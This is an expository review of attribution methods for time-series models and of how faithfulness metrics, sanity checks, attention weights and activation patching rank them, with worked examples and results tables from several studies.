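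TimeX++ (Liu and colleagues, 2024) is based on the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping as little of the input as possible while preserving what determines the output. In August 2026, an overlapping group extended it to counterfactuals under the same name. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, describe how it produces attributions:

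1. A transformer gives each cell a probability of being kept, and the software draws a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities.
2. Noise that matches the dataset fills the other cells.
3. A generator network turns the result into a smoother, more realistic series.
4. Training rewards the networks when the original model makes the same prediction for the generated series as for the real one. It penalises them for drifting from the filled series or from the data, and for masks that are fragmented or far from a preset density.

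The original model therefore never receives a crudely masked series. But the generator receives the complete original series and the mask, so it can restore evidence that the mask left out. The penalty for differing from the filled series limits this but doesn't rule it out. The density penalty doesn't favour small masks at its default setting of 0.5, despite being described as a "sparse prior", because it is lowest when every cell has an even chance of being kept.

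### Cancellation and the two cumulative metrics

Jang and colleagues argue that deletion tests give misleading results for methods that find evidence on both sides of a prediction, because the tests overwrite the K highest-scored cells together. Suppose deleting one step lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, and deleting the next restores it to 0.9. Both steps matter, but the joint change is zero. A worse map whose highest-scored steps all have weak effects in the same direction would score better.

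To prevent this cancellation, they delete the cells one at a time and add up the size of every change. Cumulative prediction difference (CPD) starts with the cells that have the largest absolute scores:

CPD = Σ from k = 0 to K − 1 of ‖F(x with top k deleted) − F(x with top k + 1 deleted)‖₁

F is the list of class probabilities, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes over all classes. In the two-class example, each deletion changes both probabilities by 0.3, so each adds 0.6 to the CPD, for a total of 1.2.

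Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) uses the same formula but starts with the lowest-scored cells:

CPP = Σ from k = 0 to K − 1 of ‖F(x with bottom k deleted) − F(x with bottom k + 1 deleted)‖₁

A good map should have a high CPD and a low CPP. *CoLaX* (2026) also deletes low-scored stretches first, but it measures how well the classifier still separates the classes, which requires the true labels. CPP can be computed without labels, and it reflects changes that leave the predicted class the same.

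### TIMING

In the same paper, Jang and colleagues introduced TIMING, a variant of integrated gradients. Instead of scaling the whole series up from zero, TIMING keeps randomly chosen segments at their real values while it scales the rest. With a mask M that is 1 for scaled cells and 0 for cells kept at their real values, a scaled cell gets

xₜ · ∫₀¹ ∂f(α·M·x + (1 − M)·x)/∂xₜ dα

and its final score is the average over random masks that scale it. The default is 50 segments of 10 to 48 steps, each in one channel. Computing a full integral for every mask would be slow, so the software draws a new mask at each point along a single path. It takes about 0.04 seconds per patient record.

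The function f(x) = 2·x₁ + max(x₃, x₄) with input (1, 5, 4, 3) shows what this changes. Ordinary integrated gradients gives step 3 all 4 units of the maximum. If TIMING keeps x₄ at 3 while it scales x₃, step 3 gets only 1 unit, because x₃ exceeds x₄ only in the last quarter of the path. If masks keep x₄ fixed half of the time, step 3 averages 2.5, which is its Shapley value. Step 4 still gets zero, because x₄ never exceeds x₃ while x₄ is being scaled. The scores now add up to 4.5, although the output is 6. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that TIMING gives up completeness, but in this example it still gives no credit to step 4, which integrated gradients also missed.

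### The mortality experiment

The main experiment uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The model is a small recurrent network that predicts death in hospital from 48 hours of data in 32 channels, or 1,536 cells per patient. Jang and colleagues replaced deleted cells with zeros and averaged the results over five rounds of cross-validation.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after deleting the top 10% (lower is better) | CPD over 50 deletions (higher is better) |
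|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signed order | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| ExtrMask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned order | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

The two rows for integrated gradients use the same scores but delete cells in different orders. The signed order deletes the cells with the most positive scores first, which removes only evidence for the prediction, and it changes 14.5% of predictions. The unsigned order deletes the cells with the largest scores first regardless of sign, which removes evidence both for and against the prediction, and it changes 2.6%. On the older metric, changing the deletion order alone could therefore move integrated gradients from second place to first.

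Under CPD, the unsigned order does better and TIMING comes first. On the older metric, TIMING is level with unsigned integrated gradients.

The mask methods also fail to achieve the low CPP of a good map. Jang and colleagues found that deleting the cells that ExtrMask and ContraLSP scored lowest could change predictions considerably. They attribute this to the methods' tendency to give a score of zero to evidence against the prediction. That follows because a mask that only has to preserve a prediction can leave out the evidence against it. The maps may correctly identify a sufficient set of cells and still be useless to a doctor who wants to know which readings counted against the alarm.

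The rankings also depend on how much is deleted. When Jang and colleagues deleted the top 20% instead of 10%, the share of unchanged predictions for ContraLSP fell from 0.981 to 0.921, the lowest of the 14 methods. ExtrMask's share barely changed, from 0.930 to 0.932. On a convolutional network, deleting ContraLSP's top 20% changed 42% of predictions, compared with 13% for TIMING. Yet on that network ContraLSP had the lowest CPD of eight methods, 0.132, and TIMING had the highest, 1.173.

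The CPD figures cover only the first 50 or 100 deletions, which helps to explain the conflict. CPD adds up the sizes of the successive changes in the prediction, so it can never be smaller than the joint change. On the recurrent network, deleting ContraLSP's top 20%, about 300 cells, lowered confidence by 0.127 on average. If both tests delete cells in the same order, its CPD must have reached at least 0.25 by then, compared with 0.028 after 100 deletions. ContraLSP's gates push scores towards 0 or 1, so many cells may be nearly tied at the top. If so, the first 50 are close to an arbitrary sample of the selected cells, and a metric computed from those 50 alone will underrate the full selection.

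### What CPD rewards

CPD is a good measure for a model whose output is a sum of contributions from its input cells. Deleting a cell changes the output by exactly its contribution, so ranking cells by the size of their contributions gives the highest possible CPD.

Classifiers convert such a sum into a probability, and the correct ranking may then not get the highest CPD. Suppose four steps contribute 4, 3, −2 and −1 to an evidence score z, and the model's confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Deleting them in order of absolute size takes z from 4 to 0, −3, −1 and 0, for a CPD of 2.77 over two classes. Deleting them in the order 4, −2, 3, −1 takes z from 4 to 0, 2, −1 and 0. This ranking is wrong, but its CPD is higher, at 3.41, because alternating positive and negative steps keeps the model near the decision boundary, where its confidence changes fastest.

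Jang and colleagues partly concede this. They warn that alternating positive and negative points can inflate CPD, and they ask users of signed methods not to choose the order by sign. That rule prevents deliberate manipulation, but an unsigned ranking can still alternate positive and negative points by accident. The older metric hides real influence when effects cancel. CPD avoids this because later changes can't cancel earlier ones, but for the same reason it counts every erratic response to an unfamiliar series as influence.

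The CPD comparisons also lack a random-order control, so readers cannot tell whether ContraLSP's 0.013 is worse than chance. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) uses a better-controlled deletion test, which also includes a random and a reversed ranking and specifies three replacement rules.

TIMING's lead depends partly on the replacement value. These are CPD scores after deleting 10% of the cells:

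| Data | Replacement | TIMING | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Zero | 0.597 | 0.549 | 0.522 | 0.074 |
| MIMIC-III | Average | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| Boiler faults | Zero | 1.578 | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.208 |
| Boiler faults | Average | 1.259 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.124 |
| Freezer power use | Zero | 0.409 | 0.405 | 0.397 | 0.216 |

TIMING and integrated gradients both measure contributions relative to zero, so a test that replaces values with zeros suits them, as regeneration suited GRAIL. When the test uses averages instead, TIMING only ties with GradientSHAP on MIMIC-III. On the freezer data, the standard errors are about 0.11, far larger than the gaps between the three gradient-based methods. The boiler result is much stronger because TIMING leads by a wide margin with both replacements. The gap between the gradient-based methods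 and TimeX++ is also wide in every row.

On synthetic data, CPD and the answer key rank methods differently. In the Switch-Feature dataset, a hidden state determines which of three channels sets the label at each step. ExtrMask's area under the precision curve was 0.978 and TIMING's was 0.926, while ContraLSP had the highest recall, 0.851 compared with 0.434 for TIMING. TIMING had the highest CPD of the three, 0.208 compared with 0.174 for ExtrMask and 0.158 for ContraLSP. Jang and colleagues give CPD priority because a trained model may not use the channels in the answer key. This is a fair objection to the answer key, but it doesn't show that CPD ranks the methods correctly.

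Papers in this field often introduce a metric together with a method that does well on it. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) scores blocks of steps and channels, tests the method on planted blocks of the same kind, and warns that this test may favour it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives another example of a built-in advantage. Some researchers measure faithfulness by whether the scores add up to the change in output, a test that every complete method passes by definition. Integrated gradients would pass this test and TIMING would fail it, although TIMING ranks higher under CPD.

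### Attributions from the model's own structure: TimeSliver

*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) builds a classifier that produces attributions directly, instead of explaining a finished model. The network cuts a series into overlapping segments and computes a vector of learned features, q, for each. It also sorts the readings into levels, such as low, medium and high, and records how often each level occurs in a segment in a vector z. For each segment, it multiplies every entry of z by every entry of q. It then adds the products across all segments to form a table P and computes the class scores from P with a linear layer.

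Because P is a sum over segments and the class score is linear in P, the score splits exactly into one contribution per segment, plus a constant. The published attributions lose this exactness through normalisation. For each entry of P, they divide each segment's contribution by the largest contribution of the same sign, then weight the result by the size of the gradient. An entry with tiny values can then count as much as one that decides the prediction.

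Pandey and colleagues tested TimeSliver in three ways. On four synthetic datasets, its AUPRC was between 0.94 and 0.99, higher than any rival's. On real data, they kept only the highest-scored steps, set the rest to zero and retrained four kinds of network on the result. Like ROAR, this measures how much class information the steps carry, not whether the original model used them. TimeSliver's lead here was small. The area under its accuracy curve was 83.99 on sleep recordings, compared with 83.19 for integrated gradients, and 93.87 on FordA, compared with 93.65.

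The remaining test avoids cancellation more simply than CPD does, by deleting only the steps with the strongest negative attribution scores and checking whether the predicted class's score rises. On the sleep recordings, deleting 2% of the steps raised the class score by 0.26 for TimeSliver and 0.16 for integrated gradients, but the standard deviations were about 0.2. On FordA and a set of animal sounds, no method found steps whose deletion raised the class score by more than 0.02 on average.

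Pandey and colleagues adapted these tests from earlier work, but they chose all of them, and their comparison includes neither CPD nor TIMING. The maps also explain different networks: TimeSliver's explain TimeSliver itself, while most of the rival maps explain a convolutional network. TimeSliver could therefore have an advantage because its network relies more completely on the planted signal, even if its maps are no more faithful.

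### Removing concepts instead of time steps: TimeSAE

Oublal and colleagues' TimeSAE explains an existing model and needs only its outputs. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each series by a small number of active "concepts" and then rebuilds the series from them. Training pushes the original model to give the same output for the rebuilt series as for the real one. To test a concept's influence, the software switches it off, rebuilds the series and runs the model again. The faithfulness score is

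‖f(x) − f(series rebuilt without the relevant concepts)‖²

and higher is better. The formula has a flaw. It compares the damaged reconstruction with the original series instead of with the intact reconstruction, so an inaccurate autoencoder would score above zero before anyone removed a concept. It also doesn't adjust for how much of the series changes. And since integrated gradients has no concepts to switch off, it and TimeSAE cannot undergo exactly the same removal.

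TimeSAE scored highest of 11 methods on three of five datasets. CounTS, a forecasting and classification model with built-in counterfactual explanations, beat it on the other two. TIMING came third or fourth on all five, which is useful independent evidence because its developers had no part in choosing this metric. Integrated gradients came last on all five, although it came second to TIMING in the CPD results for MIMIC-III.

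Another experiment in the paper comes closer to testing faithfulness, in the sense of how accurately a method predicts effects on the model. Oublal and colleagues made 200 changes to the known ingredients of synthetic series, such as the shape or frequency of a spike, and recorded the true effect of each on the model. TimeSAE's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true effects. They also prove that TimeSAE orders two effects correctly if its total error is less than half the gap between them, and report that this condition holds on every dataset. But it can't hold for every pair of changes, or the rank correlation would be exactly 1. Oublal and colleagues chose this test too, and report results only for TimeSAE.

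### One pair of methods under several tests

All four studies include integrated gradients and TimeX++, so comparing these two methods shows most directly how a ranking depends on the test. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Study | Test | Data | Integrated gradients | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | CPD, zeros | PAM | 0.573 | 0.070 |
| Oublal and colleagues | Concept removal | PAM | 0.89 | 1.58 |
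| Pandey and colleagues | Accuracy after retraining | FordA | 93.65 | 87.85 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Accuracy after retraining | Animal sounds | 63.69 | 73.24 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Planted signal (AUPRC) | SeqComb-UV | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Zheng, Liu and colleagues | Planted signal (AUPRC) | SeqComb-UV | 0.58 | 0.85 |

The two tests on PAM, a dataset of readings from body-worn motion sensors, favour different methods, but they also used different networks. The networks probably don't fully explain the disagreement, since integrated gradients still had more than three times the CPD of TimeX++ when Jang and colleagues explained a transformer on MIMIC-III. The metric doesn't fully determine the ranking either. Under the same retraining test, integrated gradients wins on FordA, but on animal sounds it falls below random scores, which reached 67.90.

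TimeX++ does best on datasets with a planted signal. It penalizes fragmented masks on the assumption that important steps form unbroken stretches. This holds for the signal in SeqComb-UV, where the class depends on two rising or falling stretches. If a model used only a few points of each stretch, the assumption would be wrong for that model, but TimeX++ might still score well against the planted signal.

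Two studies disagree about TimeX++ on Wafer, the semiconductor dataset, and cancellation does not explain the disagreement. Zheng, Liu and colleagues deleted the 10% of cells that TimeX++ ranked highest, and the performance of their transformer fell to about 0.40, compared with 0.99 after random deletions. Jang and colleagues also deleted 10% and reported a CPD of 0.000 for TimeX++. Since the joint change cannot exceed CPD, those deletions left their recurrent network's output essentially unchanged. Either TimeX++ works on one network and not on the other, or its training failed in one of the studies. Pandey and colleagues note that TimeX++ has multiple components and hyperparameters. A group that runs another group's method as a baseline has less reason to tune these well.

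In their deletion test on real data, Zheng, Liu and colleagues compare TimeX++ only with TimeX, Dynamask and random scores, leaving out integrated gradients. They too chose their own metrics, though from tests that earlier groups had established. To settle the Wafer conflict, someone would have to apply both groups' versions of TimeX++ to the same two trained networks and report the joint change and CPD for each, along with a random order.

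## Checks that randomise the model, repeat the explanation or look inside

Deletion tests run a trained model on altered series, so their results depend partly on how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can instead keep the series unchanged and replace the network's parameters with random numbers. If the attribution map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned.

### Scrambling the network's parameters

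Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed this check for image classifiers:

1. Compute the attribution map for the trained network.
2. Replace the parameters of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the layer before it as well, and continue back to the first layer.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by rank correlation.

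They also randomised single layers while keeping the others intact. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks memorised them, then compared these networks' maps with those of normally trained networks.

Gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomised, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU unit, gave the same map even when every layer was random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

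For integrated gradients, the signed scores lost their correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the sizes of the scores stayed similar, and a bird in one photograph remained visible in the map. The sizes stayed similar because the method multiplies by the input value. If the input values and the gradients of two unrelated networks are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the products of input and gradient are uncorrelated between the networks. The logarithms of the products' sizes still have a correlation of 0.5, because both products contain the same input value. In a flat series with one tall spike, the spike would therefore get a high score under almost any network.

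Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that fails the check cannot help debug a model. A failure is strong evidence against a method, but a trained network and a random one may both respond to the same spike, in which case faithful maps of the two would look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the outcome depends on the data. On images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed the check, because its maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

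A pass proves much less, because it shows only that the map changes with the parameters. Even a method that returned new random numbers each time would pass.

### Nine methods on time series

Löffler and colleagues included the check among six measures for time series. The last column of the table shows how a map that gives every time step the same score would perform.

| Measure | What a good score means | Constant map |
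|---|---|---|
| Sanity | The map changes as layers are randomised | Worst possible |
| Faithfulness | Confidence falls when the mean replaces high-scored values | Depends on how ties are broken |
| Sensitivity | Maps for the most and least likely classes differ (low cosine similarity) | Worst possible |
| Robustness | Small changes to the series change the map little: the maximum of ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ is low | Best possible |
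| Stability | Series of the same class have similar maps, after stretching time to align them | Best possible |
| Localisation | High scores cover the labelled segment | High if the model labels the segment correctly |

They applied nine attribution methods to two convolutional networks on six classification datasets. They measured localisation separately, on recordings from an electric screwdriver in which every time step has a label. No method did well on everything:

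- **Sanity:** gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP scored high. Layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM (the product of guided backpropagation and GradCAM) scored low.
- **Faithfulness:** GradCAM and Guided GradCAM were above average and integrated gradients below when the test overwrote single values. The first two did comparatively poorly when it overwrote whole stretches.
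- **Sensitivity:** GradCAM separated the classes best, while integrated gradients and guided backpropagation gave similar maps for every class.
- **Robustness:** layer-wise relevance propagation, GradCAM and KernelSHAP did well, and gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did poorly.
- **Stability:** Guided GradCAM was highly stable on all datasets, although it had failed the sanity check.

Löffler and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness and sanity first and discarding any method that scores low on either. Sensitivity and robustness come next, and stability and localisation matter only for the methods that remain. They also advise choosing the model's regularisation with care, because it affects faithfulness. On the FordA engine data, networks within 1% of each other in accuracy had clearly different faithfulness scores.

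Löffler and colleagues illustrate this procedure with a network trained on FordB. Gradients, integrated gradients and LIME passed the first stage. But a map of random numbers also scored high on sanity and reached 0.57 on faithfulness, which the researchers take as a sign that the faithfulness scores are not entirely reliable.

They then rejected integrated gradients for low sensitivity, but this step is doubtful. FordB has two classes, whose probabilities add up to 1, so the signed integrated-gradients maps for the two probabilities are each the exact negative of the other and would get the best possible sensitivity score. The score was probably low because the software computed maps for the raw class scores instead, or ignored signs.

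### Repeating the explanation after a small change

*Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 attribution methods on a convolutional network, using 100 test series from each of six datasets. Its randomisation test used recordings of pen movements. Randomising only the upper layers left guided backpropagation's map close to the original, but the other methods' rank correlations with their original maps fell by 0.5 or more. Randomising the first layer changed every method's map completely.

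They also measured infidelity, which Yeh and other researchers introduced in 2019. It is the average squared error when the scores φ predict the effect of a random change I to the series:

infidelity = average of [ Σ Iₜφₜ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Infidelity is close to a direct measure of faithfulness, but it treats each score as a rate of change. For the four-step function f(x) = 2·x₁ + max(x₃, x₄) with input (1, 5, 4, 3), lowering x₃ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1. The gradient's score of 1 for step 3 predicts this exactly. Integrated gradients gives step 3 a score of 4, which is an amount of output, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.4. Infidelity therefore favours gradients unless the software rescales such scores first.

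Mercier and colleagues report that gradient-based methods did best on infidelity. The differences were small, with an average gap of 7.2% between the best and worst methods, and one pair of results suggests that they are mostly noise. Feature ablation overwrites a value, and feature permutation swaps it with one from another series. The two methods have identical results, to the last published digit, on every measure except infidelity, so they almost certainly produced the same maps. Yet on the ECG5000 heartbeat data, feature permutation had the second-best infidelity of the 12 methods (0.795) and feature ablation the worst (0.846). This gap apparently came from the random choice of input changes used to compute infidelity.

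The study also doesn't compare the methods with an all-zero map. Such a map predicts no effect, so its infidelity is the average squared change in the output. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether any of the 12 methods predicted the changes better than a map of zeros would.

Perturbation-based methods, such as occlusion, did better on two other measures, sensitivity and continuity. Sensitivity, which Löffler and colleagues call robustness, is how much the map changes after a small change to the series. Continuity is the average absolute difference between the scores of neighbouring time steps. Lower values are better for both. The table shows both measures for the pen recordings, along with the result of an insertion test, which is the share of the data that the researchers had to restore, highest-scored first, before 90% of predictions matched the originals.

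| Method | Sensitivity | Continuity | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.000 | 0.001 | 55% |
| Occlusion | 0.017 | 0.018 | 19% |
| Gradient | 0.113 | 0.075 | 34% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.114 | 0.037 | 12% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.392 | 0.037 | 12% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.941 | 0.109 | 15% |

Dynamask has the steadiest and smoothest maps but needs by far the most data. It pushes its scores towards 0 or 1, so small changes to the series don't affect them, but the many tied scores make a poor ranking. KernelSHAP has the least steady maps and needs only 15% of the data. Part of its instability may come from random sampling, which can make KernelSHAP and sampled Shapley values give a different map each time they run, even if the series hasn't changed. Running each method twice on the same series would show how much of the instability comes from sampling.

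A constant map would score a perfect zero on both sensitivity and continuity but fail the sanity check. However, it is easy to construct wrong maps that do as well as right ones on all these checks. Reversing each of a method's maps in time, so that the first step gets the last step's score, does not change the results for sanity, robustness, stability, continuity or the difference between classes, because these measures compare maps with other maps or scores with neighbouring scores. Only a measure that runs the model on changed inputs, such as a deletion test or infidelity, can show that the reversed maps are wrong.

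Agreement between methods has the same weakness. In Mercier and colleagues' comparison, KernelSHAP and Dynamask differed most from the other methods, but this doesn't make them the least faithful. Methods that agree can share an error, as gradients, occlusion and integrated gradients did when they gave step 4 of the four-step function no credit. Some methods also agree because they are mathematically equivalent under certain conditions. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, for ReLU networks without bias terms and with a zero reference, common versions of DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to input times gradient. In that case, agreement among the three maps counts as only one piece of evidence.

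### The dispute over attention weights

A transformer's attention layers replace each position's content with a weighted average over all positions. The weights come free with every prediction, so it is tempting to use them as a heat map. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that this is a mistake. Their argument, which *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (2026) summarises, has two parts:

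- If attention weights show what matters, they should agree with other measures of importance. In fact they often correlate poorly with gradient-based measures.
- If a set of weights explains a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. In fact very different weights can give nearly the same one.

The first part uses gradients as the standard for attributions. Gradients can themselves be wrong about larger changes, so poor agreement doesn't show whether the attributions or the gradients are wrong.

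Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to the second part later that year. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each input while keeping the rest of the network fixed, even though a trained network computes those weights itself and learned its other parameters along with them. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they treat attention as one plausible hypothesis that researchers should test against the model.

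The two sides use different standards. Someone who wants a plausible account of a prediction can accept several, but alternative weights are a warning to anyone who needs the scores to predict what happens if a reading changes. Such alternatives are to be expected in time series. If steps 3 and 4 carry nearly the same content, attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 produce nearly the same average as 0.2 and 0.8, but the two heat maps highlight different steps.

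Attention in time-series transformers is also hard to interpret because one position can hold many time steps. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, study PatchTST, a forecaster whose positions each hold 16 consecutive time steps, and iTransformer, whose positions each hold the whole history of one channel. Attention weights in iTransformer therefore can't single out time steps at all.

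PatchTST can also use a time step without attending to it, because its final layer takes input directly from every position. When Kim and Kim trained PatchTST with no attention, its average error on eight benchmarks was only 2.0% higher than the full model's. Switching off attention in a model already trained with it raised the error by 14.4%, so the normal model does use attention. But its attention map doesn't show what the final layer takes directly from each position.

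Tests on time-series models are scarce, and *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* notes that much of the original debate concerned language tasks and recurrent networks. One test, in the paper on *CVTA* (2026), a prediction model for irregularly sampled series, sets the attention weights of three variables to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1 and measures the change in error. Removing the three least-attended variables had almost no effect, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful.

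A weighted average nearly guarantees that result. If the three smallest weights add up to 0.01, removing them shifts the average by at most 1% of the distance between the removed content and the rest. The test confirms that small weights contribute little to that layer, but a variable with a small weight there could still influence the prediction through other parts of the network. Overwriting the variable in the input would test this.

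### Activation patching

Attention maps only observe the network. Activation patching intervenes in it, by copying internal values (activations) from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on a "clean" series that it classifies correctly, and store its activations.
2. Run it on a "corrupt" series that it gets wrong, but replace the activations of one component with the stored ones.
3. Record how much the probability of the true class rises.

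A large rise shows that the component's clean activations are enough to correct the prediction. Copying the component's activations from the corrupt run to the clean one tests whether the clean activations are necessary for the correct prediction.

Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, applied patching to a transformer that identifies nine speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels, with 25 time steps and 12 channels. The model has three layers, each with eight attention heads that compute their own attention weights. For one recording it misclassified, the model gave the true speaker a probability of 0.11. Patching all the heads in the first layer raised that probability by about 0.89, to almost 1, and patching only Head 6 in that layer raised it by 0.68.

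They then patched Head 6 at one position at a time. No single position raised the probability by more than 0.064, and the 25 effects added up to only 0.43. The five strongest patches from any head and position together brought the probability to 0.54, but adding the sixth lowered it to 0.48. Steps therefore interact inside the network too, and such interactions make it impossible for any heat map to predict the effect of every joint deletion.

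Patching one position doesn't isolate one time step either. In this model, three convolutional layers mix neighbouring readings before the attention layers, so each position draws on nine time steps.

The two pairs of recordings reported in the paper point to different heads. In the second pair, Head 3 had the largest effect, 0.19, and Head 6 had 0.15. The donor and the recipient also belonged to the same class in both pairs. Copying a whole layer from a correctly classified recording of the right speaker might restore the right answer whatever that layer normally does. Only patches from other donors would show whether the copied content matters.

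*A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) includes such controls. Foundation models are large forecasters trained on many datasets, and this study patched two of them, TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos 2. It ran two experiments, called transfer and recovery, and measured forecast error:

| Experiment | No patch | Donor with matching rule | Donor with opposite rule | Random donor | Donor with shuffled history |
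|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, transfer | 0.278 | 0.257 | 0.303 | 0.315 | 0.268 |
| Chronos, transfer | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.300 | 0.287 | 0.291 |
| Chronos, recovery | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.204 | 0.210 | 0.205 |

In TimesFM, the matching donor improved results and the opposite donor made them worse, which is good evidence that the patched activations carry the rule. But the shuffled donor produced about half of the improvement. In Chronos, the matching donor made no difference to transfer, and in the recovery experiment even the opposite donor reduced the error. The improvement from 0.211 to 0.198 would have looked like a clear success without the control columns.

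The choice of component can also bias the result. Kim and Kim corrupted PatchTST's input by shuffling it in chunks of 16 steps, then restored the clean output of either the attention or the feed-forward part of the first layer. Restoring the feed-forward part recovered more accuracy on seven of eight datasets. Kim and Kim don't count this as evidence that the feed-forward part matters more, because it comes after attention and its clean output already contains attention's contribution. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of language models, likewise warns that patching results depend on the pair of inputs, the kind of corruption and the measure of success.

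Other interventions show that internal features can influence forecasts, but not what a particular forecast relied on. *time2time* (2025) copied activations from the 2008 market crash into forecasts for calm data from 2017, which consistently altered the forecasts in all four sizes of Chronos it tested. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra removed 392 learned features one at a time from a version of Chronos, and every removal made the forecasts worse. Removing random directions of the same size would show how much of that damage is specific to the features.

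### Does patching agree with input attributions?

No published study appears to measure how closely activation patching agrees with input attributions on the same time-series model. The thesis behind the vowel experiments, Kalnare's *Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks* (2025), compares patching with SHAP and LIME only in general terms, such as computational demands and ease of use. It also plots the attention weights of Head 6, which are concentrated on a few steps, notably some near the end. The largest patching effects were at positions 1, 16, 21 and 23. Kalnare does not give a correlation between the attention weights and the patching effects, and warns against expecting them to match.

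Patching and input attribution would agree easily at the input, because patching a single reading before the first layer replaces it with the donor's reading, which is occlusion with an unusual replacement value. Agreement would be hard to interpret deeper in the network. Patching a head in a later layer measures everything that passes through that head, from many time steps, while an input attribution measures one time step through all the heads, so the two could differ without either being wrong.

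*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) changed each input of a transformer by one standard deviation and found that the average effects correlated strongly with gradient-based attributions, especially on linear data. Both measures concern the input, and for a linear model they must agree once the inputs have the same scale.

*NVExplain* (2026) derives attributions for forecasts from changes in a model's internal state over time. On influenza data, 67.1% of its attributions passed a faithfulness test, compared with 76.1% for integrated gradients. The paper still takes this result as a sign that internal states identify the relevant time steps better than input attributions do, because its method is competitive and needs far less computation. The figures support the claim about computation but not the one about faithfulness.

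## Studies of hospital monitoring and forecasting models

Most of the classifiers in the preceding tests make one prediction from a whole series. A hospital monitoring model instead updates its prediction whenever new readings arrive, and a forecasting model predicts many future values at once. Each of these outputs has its own attribution map, so researchers must choose an output before they can say which time step mattered. For forecasts, they identify an input step by its lag (how far back it is from the start of the forecast) and an output by its horizon (how far ahead it is).

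*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) applies attribution methods to a model that reads 231 variables every five minutes for a week, or 2,016 time steps. The attribution map for one prediction contains 465,696 scores, and the maps for all 2,016 predictions contain about 939 million.

### How a map should change from one step to the next

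Suppose a monitoring model computes a risk score from the last three hourly readings, with weights of 0.6 for the latest, 0.3 for the one before and 0.1 for the oldest. The readings for hours 1 to 4 are 2, 4, 5 and 5. The model is linear, so occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the same scores against a reference of zero:

| Reading | Map at hour 3 | Map at hour 4 | Change |
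|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 0.2 | outside the window | −0.2 |
| Hour 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Hour 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Hour 4 | not yet taken | 3.0 | +3.0 |
| Total (the risk score) | 4.4 | 4.9 | +0.5 |

Between the two maps, the score for the hour 3 reading falls by half and the highest score moves to hour 4, although the model's rule hasn't changed and the last two readings are identical. The latest reading scores 3.0 both times when the scores are arranged by lag, but a correct map arranged by clock time has to change.

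### Two patients in circulatory failure

Yadav and Subbian trained a model on 23,643 intensive-care stays from the HiRID database and tested it on 5,069. At every time step, the model predicts whether circulatory failure will begin within the next 12 hours. It is a small version of CrossFormer, a transformer that groups neighbouring time steps into segments, with an added mask meant to hide later readings from earlier predictions. The model's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.68, compared with 0.35 for a standard transformer and about 0.05 for guessing.

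Yadav and Subbian applied 14 attribution methods to the records of two patients, each with seven complete days of data and more than one period of circulatory failure. For each patient, they compared the attribution maps at two adjacent five-minute steps during circulatory failure, steps 199 and 200 for Patient A and steps 1,099 and 1,100 for Patient B. The maps from gradient, SHAP and occlusion methods changed sharply between the two steps. Yadav and Subbian count this as a failure of the methods, because a patient already in circulatory failure should not change much in five minutes.

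That argument is about the patient, but an attribution map describes the model, so a changed map is unfaithful only if the model's behaviour stayed the same. The study doesn't report the model's predictions at any of the four steps, and predictions can jump even when a patient is stable. In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) plot one patient's predicted risk of death and find it very noisy. To reduce the noise, they add a penalty to the training, η · Σ (pₜ − pₜ₋₁)², where pₜ is the risk at step t. With η = 0.005, much of the noise disappears and the curve keeps its shape.

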